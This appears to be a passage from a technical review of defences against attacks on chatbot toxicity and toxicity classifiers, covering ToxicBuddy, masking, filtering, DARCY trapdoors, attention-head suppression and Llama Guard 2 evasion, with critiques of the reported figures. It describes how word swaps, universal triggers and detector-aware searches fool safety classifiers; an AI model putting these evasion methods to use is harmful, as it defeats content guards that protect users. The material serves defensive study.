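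The percentages alone don't show that most of the improvement was an illusion, because each is calculated from a different starting count. The defence acts only on texts that Toxic-bert flags, and Toxic-bert was the least sensitive of the three classifiers in this study. Suppose Toxic-bert flagged 100 continuations and masking made 81 of them harmless according to all three classifiers. If Perspective had flagged the same 100 and another 161, its count would fall by 81 out of 261, or 31%. If the safety classifier had flagged 352, including the same 100, its count would fall by 23%. The differences between these percentages would then come entirely from texts that the defence never altered.

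The figures are equally consistent with a less effective defence. All three classifiers might have flagged the same 100 continuations, and Perspective might still flag 50 of the 81 that Toxic-bert no longer flagged after masking. In that case, most of those 81 rewrites would have succeeded only against Toxic-bert.

An evaluator can separate these cases by looking at the rewritten texts on their own. Let $c$ be the share of the scoring classifier's flagged texts that the guarding classifier also flagged, and $r$ the share of those that the scoring classifier no longer flags after rewriting. Leaving aside harmless texts that rewriting made worse,

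$$\text{measured reduction}=c\,r.$$

In the first case, $c$ is 0.38 and $r$ is 0.81; in the second, $c$ is 1 and $r$ is 0.31. Lowering the guard's threshold could raise $c$, but only better rewriting can raise $r$.

Scoring a defence with the same classifier that guards the dialogue still has some uses. If the guard keeps flagging the replies, the defence has failed by its own standard. The number of masked tokens also shows how much of the user's message the defence discards. But such a test can't show that the accepted replies are harmless, because it doesn't count the toxic replies that the guard missed. A defence that changes the subject replaces flagged replies with a sentence known to be safe, so the guard's misses are the main thing left to measure.

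Mehrabi and colleagues acknowledge that masking may fail when no single token makes a sentence toxic, as with politely worded hostility. Their tools also need access to the models' internals. When the chatbot is closed, they suggest using a more accessible model as a stand-in, but expect the defence to work less well.

### Filtering, distillation and retraining

Si and colleagues tested three defences against ToxicBuddy. The first is a safety filter, a ParlAI classifier that replaces unsafe text with a marker. The designer then decides what the chatbot says instead. The second, distillation, replaces the large BlenderBot with the medium version distilled from it. The third, recovery training, fine-tunes the large model on SaFeRDialogues, about 10,000 dialogues in which people respond to uncivil remarks and steer the conversation back to something pleasant.

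The table gives non-toxic-to-toxic rates for the large BlenderBot. Perspective scored the replies and was not part of any of the defences.

| Queries | No defence | Distillation | Recovery training | Safety filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 6.67% | 3.27% | 2.77% | 0.80% |
| Selected clusters | 10.57% | 4.03% | 3.97% | 1.07% |
| Common openings | 9.90% | 3.97% | 5.73% | 1.23% |

The filter removed nearly nine tenths of the counted successes on this chatbot. On DialoGPT, where Perspective and the safety classifier disagreed most, it cut the rate for the basic queries by about two thirds, from 8.27% to 2.93%.

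Si and colleagues consider the filter the most effective defence but say that it makes the chatbot much less useful, because people who send harmless messages don't get a proper answer. They give no figure for this. The safety classifier they used for scoring flagged at most 0.31% of replies to polite messages, so a similar filter applied only to replies would rarely interrupt a polite conversation. However, the filter lowered DialoGPT's rate of toxic replies by 5.34 percentage points, although the scoring classifier had flagged only 3.70% of all its replies. The filter must therefore have used a different version or setting, or have blocked some of the users' messages as well, so its effect on people who send harmless messages is hard to judge.

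For distillation, GPT-2's perplexity on polite conversation was 27.98 for the large model and 27.32 for the medium one, so the replies were about equally fluent. But perplexity is a weak measure of usefulness, since a chatbot that gave everyone the same bland sentence could also score well.

The researchers' own labels give another reason for caution about the filter. In their sample of queries and replies, 78% of the texts the safety classifier flagged were toxic, but it caught only 27% of all the texts that people had judged toxic. Perspective caught 64%. A low toxicity rate after filtering could therefore leave out toxic replies that both classifiers miss.

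The attack was also at a disadvantage because Si and colleagues did not rebuild it against the defended chatbots. The reductions in the table apply to the old queries, and a rebuilt attack might succeed more often.

### Classifiers that attackers can fool

Attackers can also target the toxicity classifier itself. In *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor*, Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues (2023) made small automatic changes to toxic texts that classifiers built on BERT and DistilBERT had correctly flagged. Over 98% of the attacks succeeded against classifiers that can assign several labels at once, such as insult and threat. In one example, changing one word lowered the toxicity score from 93% to less than 1%.

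In some of the examples Bespalov and colleagues give for variants of their attack, the change replaced the offensive word with a harmless one. A classifier that accepts the new text may be right, even though the attack counts as a success. Human labels for the changed texts would show how much of the 98% is due to such cases.

To harden the classifiers, Bespalov and colleagues used adversarial training, adding altered texts with their correct labels to the training data. After retraining, the score for the altered example rose to 87%. They also trained on texts from several attacks at once, and report that adversarial training made the classifiers more robust even to attacks not used in training.

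Training a classifier against word swaps may not protect it from universal triggers, which add words to a text instead of changing the ones already there. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) found that such training consistently helped against word swaps but did not reliably help against inserted content, and sometimes made models more vulnerable to it. The models in that study rank search results or score chatbot answers, so toxicity classifiers may not fail in the same way, but the finding is a reason to test them on both kinds of attack.

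*Optimus* uses a toxicity classifier both to filter toxic examples out of the training data and to create the examples meant to correct the chatbot, so fooling the classifier undermines both steps.

### Trapdoors for universal triggers

DARCY, the defence in which Le and colleagues plant decoy words for the trigger search to find, works in three steps:

1. For each label an attacker might want, choose one or more trapdoor words. The choice favours words that move texts far from the other labels.
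2. Add these words to training texts with other labels, and train the classifier to give the altered texts the attacker's label. The trapdoors then become easy solutions for the trigger search to find.
3. Train a second network, the detector, to recognise trapdoors from the output of the classifier's last layer. A search may end on a word similar to a trapdoor, so a simple list of forbidden words would not be enough.

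Le and colleagues tested DARCY against attackers with different knowledge.

| Attacker | Result |
|---|---|
| Runs the ordinary search, unaware of the trapdoors | Up to 99% of attacks detected, usually with less than 2% false alarms |
| Skips the 20 best candidates at each step | 85% to 100% detected with five trapdoors per label, 2% to 88% with one |
| Knows about the trapdoors and trains a copy of the detector | Almost none detected with one trapdoor per label, over 98% with ten or more |
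| Has the detector itself | Detection falls sharply, however many trapdoors there are |

The last row shows a weakness in DARCY's design. DARCY trains the classifier to mislabel texts that contain a trapdoor, so an attacker who gets past the detector has a trigger that works because the defender put it there.

A simpler defence runs the trigger search against the defender's own classifier and trains a detector on the triggers it finds. In some tests it did almost as well as DARCY. When attackers skipped the best candidates for BERT on one set of film reviews, it detected 95.2% of attacks, compared with 85.3% for DARCY with five trapdoors. DARCY did better on most other combinations of classifier and dataset.

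Most alarms would be false wherever triggers are rare. If one message in 1,000 contained a trigger, a detector that catches 99% of triggers and wrongly flags 2% of other messages would raise about 21 alarms per 1,000 messages, and only one of those alarms would be real.

Le and colleagues tested DARCY on classifiers of sentiment, subjectivity and news topics, so its performance on toxicity is unknown. DARCY would not help against ToxicBuddy, which uses no gradient search for DARCY's trapdoors to catch.

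### Suppressing part of the classifier

Retraining is slow, and defenders may have to repeat it for each new attack. In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, Furniturewala and Zubiaga looked for the parts of a classifier that an attack exploits and switched them off. They studied BERT and RoBERTa, which each have 144 attention heads, units that pass information between words. They set the output of one head at a time to zero and measured how the classifier's accuracy changed on texts that had fooled it.

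They trained each model separately on two datasets. Jigsaw contains comments people wrote, many of them openly rude. ToxiGen contains statements that the language model GPT-3 generated about 13 minority groups, and its hostility is often subtle. For RoBERTa on Jigsaw, suppressing one head raised accuracy on the attacked texts by 70.4 percentage points.

Furniturewala and Zubiaga then compared suppressing two heads with two other defences. Adversarial training here disturbs the classifier's internal representation of the words, and data augmentation adds attacked texts to the training set. The table gives accuracy under attack, with accuracy on ordinary texts in parentheses.

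| Classifier and dataset | Two heads suppressed | Adversarial training | Data augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 66.0% (94.7%) | 42.7% (95.0%) | 65.8% (88.7%) |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 73.1% (93.9%) | 69.0% (94.9%) | 59.1% (83.6%) |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 29.1% (81.4%) | 35.0% (83.2%) | 45.3% (82.9%) |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 29.8% (85.5%) | 38.7% (86.9%) | 58.9% (86.5%) |

Suppression performs best on Jigsaw and augmentation on ToxiGen. Furniturewala and Zubiaga attribute this to how the classifiers spread the decision across heads. On Jigsaw, much of it passes through a single head, so switching that head off blocks the attack, whereas on ToxiGen it is spread over many. The adversarial training figures for Jigsaw are fragile because they come from the best round of training. One round later, accuracy under attack had dropped to 10.9% for BERT and 12.4% for RoBERTa.

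The Jigsaw results look much less useful for a guard once toxic and harmless texts are separated. The attack made toxic texts pass as harmless and harmless texts look toxic. It fooled RoBERTa on 2,415 of 7,400 Jigsaw texts, but only 583 of the 7,400 were toxic. At least three quarters of the texts behind the 70.4-point recovery were therefore harmless ones that the classifier had wrongly flagged.

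Furniturewala and Zubiaga also repeated the test with different shares of toxic text. For RoBERTa on Jigsaw, suppressing two heads recovered 87.06 points when 10% of the texts were toxic and 9.90 points when 90% were. If $b_N$ is the recovery on harmless texts and $b_T$ the recovery on toxic ones, then

$$0.9\,b_N+0.1\,b_T=87.06,\qquad 0.1\,b_N+0.9\,b_T=9.90,$$

which gives about 97 points for harmless texts and almost zero for toxic ones. The table applies the same calculation to all four classifiers, and to the accuracy they lose on ordinary toxic texts that nobody has altered.

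| Classifier and dataset | Recovery, harmless texts | Recovery, toxic texts | Loss on ordinary toxic texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 74 points | 0 points | 21 points |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 97 points | 0 points | 41 points |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 34 points | 13 points | 2 points |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 26 points | 40 points | none |

On Jigsaw, suppression removes false alarms but does not help the classifier catch disguised toxic text, and it makes the classifier miss much more undisguised toxic text. This fits Furniturewala and Zubiaga's finding that the suppressed heads mainly detect toxicity. The extra misses barely show in the accuracy on ordinary Jigsaw texts, because a classifier that called every text harmless would be right 92.1% of the time. On ToxiGen, suppression recovers some of the toxic texts, but augmentation performs better overall.

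The recovery figures also come from texts made to fool the original classifier. An attacker who knew about the suppressed heads could run the attack again on the altered model.

The same approach partly worked on Llama Guard 2, a guard model with 8 billion parameters. A direct attack on ToxiGen texts succeeded 80.5% of the time, while texts made to fool BERT or RoBERTa fooled it at most 15% of the time. Suppressing one of its 1,024 attention heads recovered 37.3 points. Furniturewala and Zubiaga did not measure how this affected its performance on ordinary texts, a serious omission given the Jigsaw results.

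### Differences between groups

A defence that works well on average can still do poorly on texts about particular groups. Suppressing two attention heads in BERT recovered 67.1 points on attacked Jigsaw comments that mentioned some group. It recovered 49.7 points on comments mentioning Black people, 57.5 on those mentioning White people and 81.8 on those mentioning Buddhists. On ToxiGen, the recovery ranged from 9.8 points for statements about Chinese people to more than 40 for those about Native Americans.

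The most extreme Jigsaw figures are unreliable. Recovery reached 100 points for comments about intellectual or learning disabilities and 90 for comments about Hindus, but both groups had fewer than 30 attacked comments, as did Buddhists. The ToxiGen samples are also small, averaging about 55 attacked statements per group.

Strictly, these are differences in recovery, although Furniturewala and Zubiaga describe them as unequal vulnerability to attack. The comparison includes only texts on which the attack had already succeeded. Comparing vulnerability would require the share of attempts that succeeded for each group.

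The mix of toxic and harmless comments may explain part of the gap on Jigsaw. If BERT recovers 74% of harmless comments and no toxic ones, a group's recovery falls to about 50% when a third of its attacked comments are toxic. Recovery may therefore be lower for comments about Black people because more of those comments were toxic, not because the attack exploited a different part of the classifier. Separate error rates for toxic and harmless texts about each group would settle this. They would also show who is harmed, since a missed insult exposes members of the group to abuse, while a false alarm suppresses harmless talk about them.
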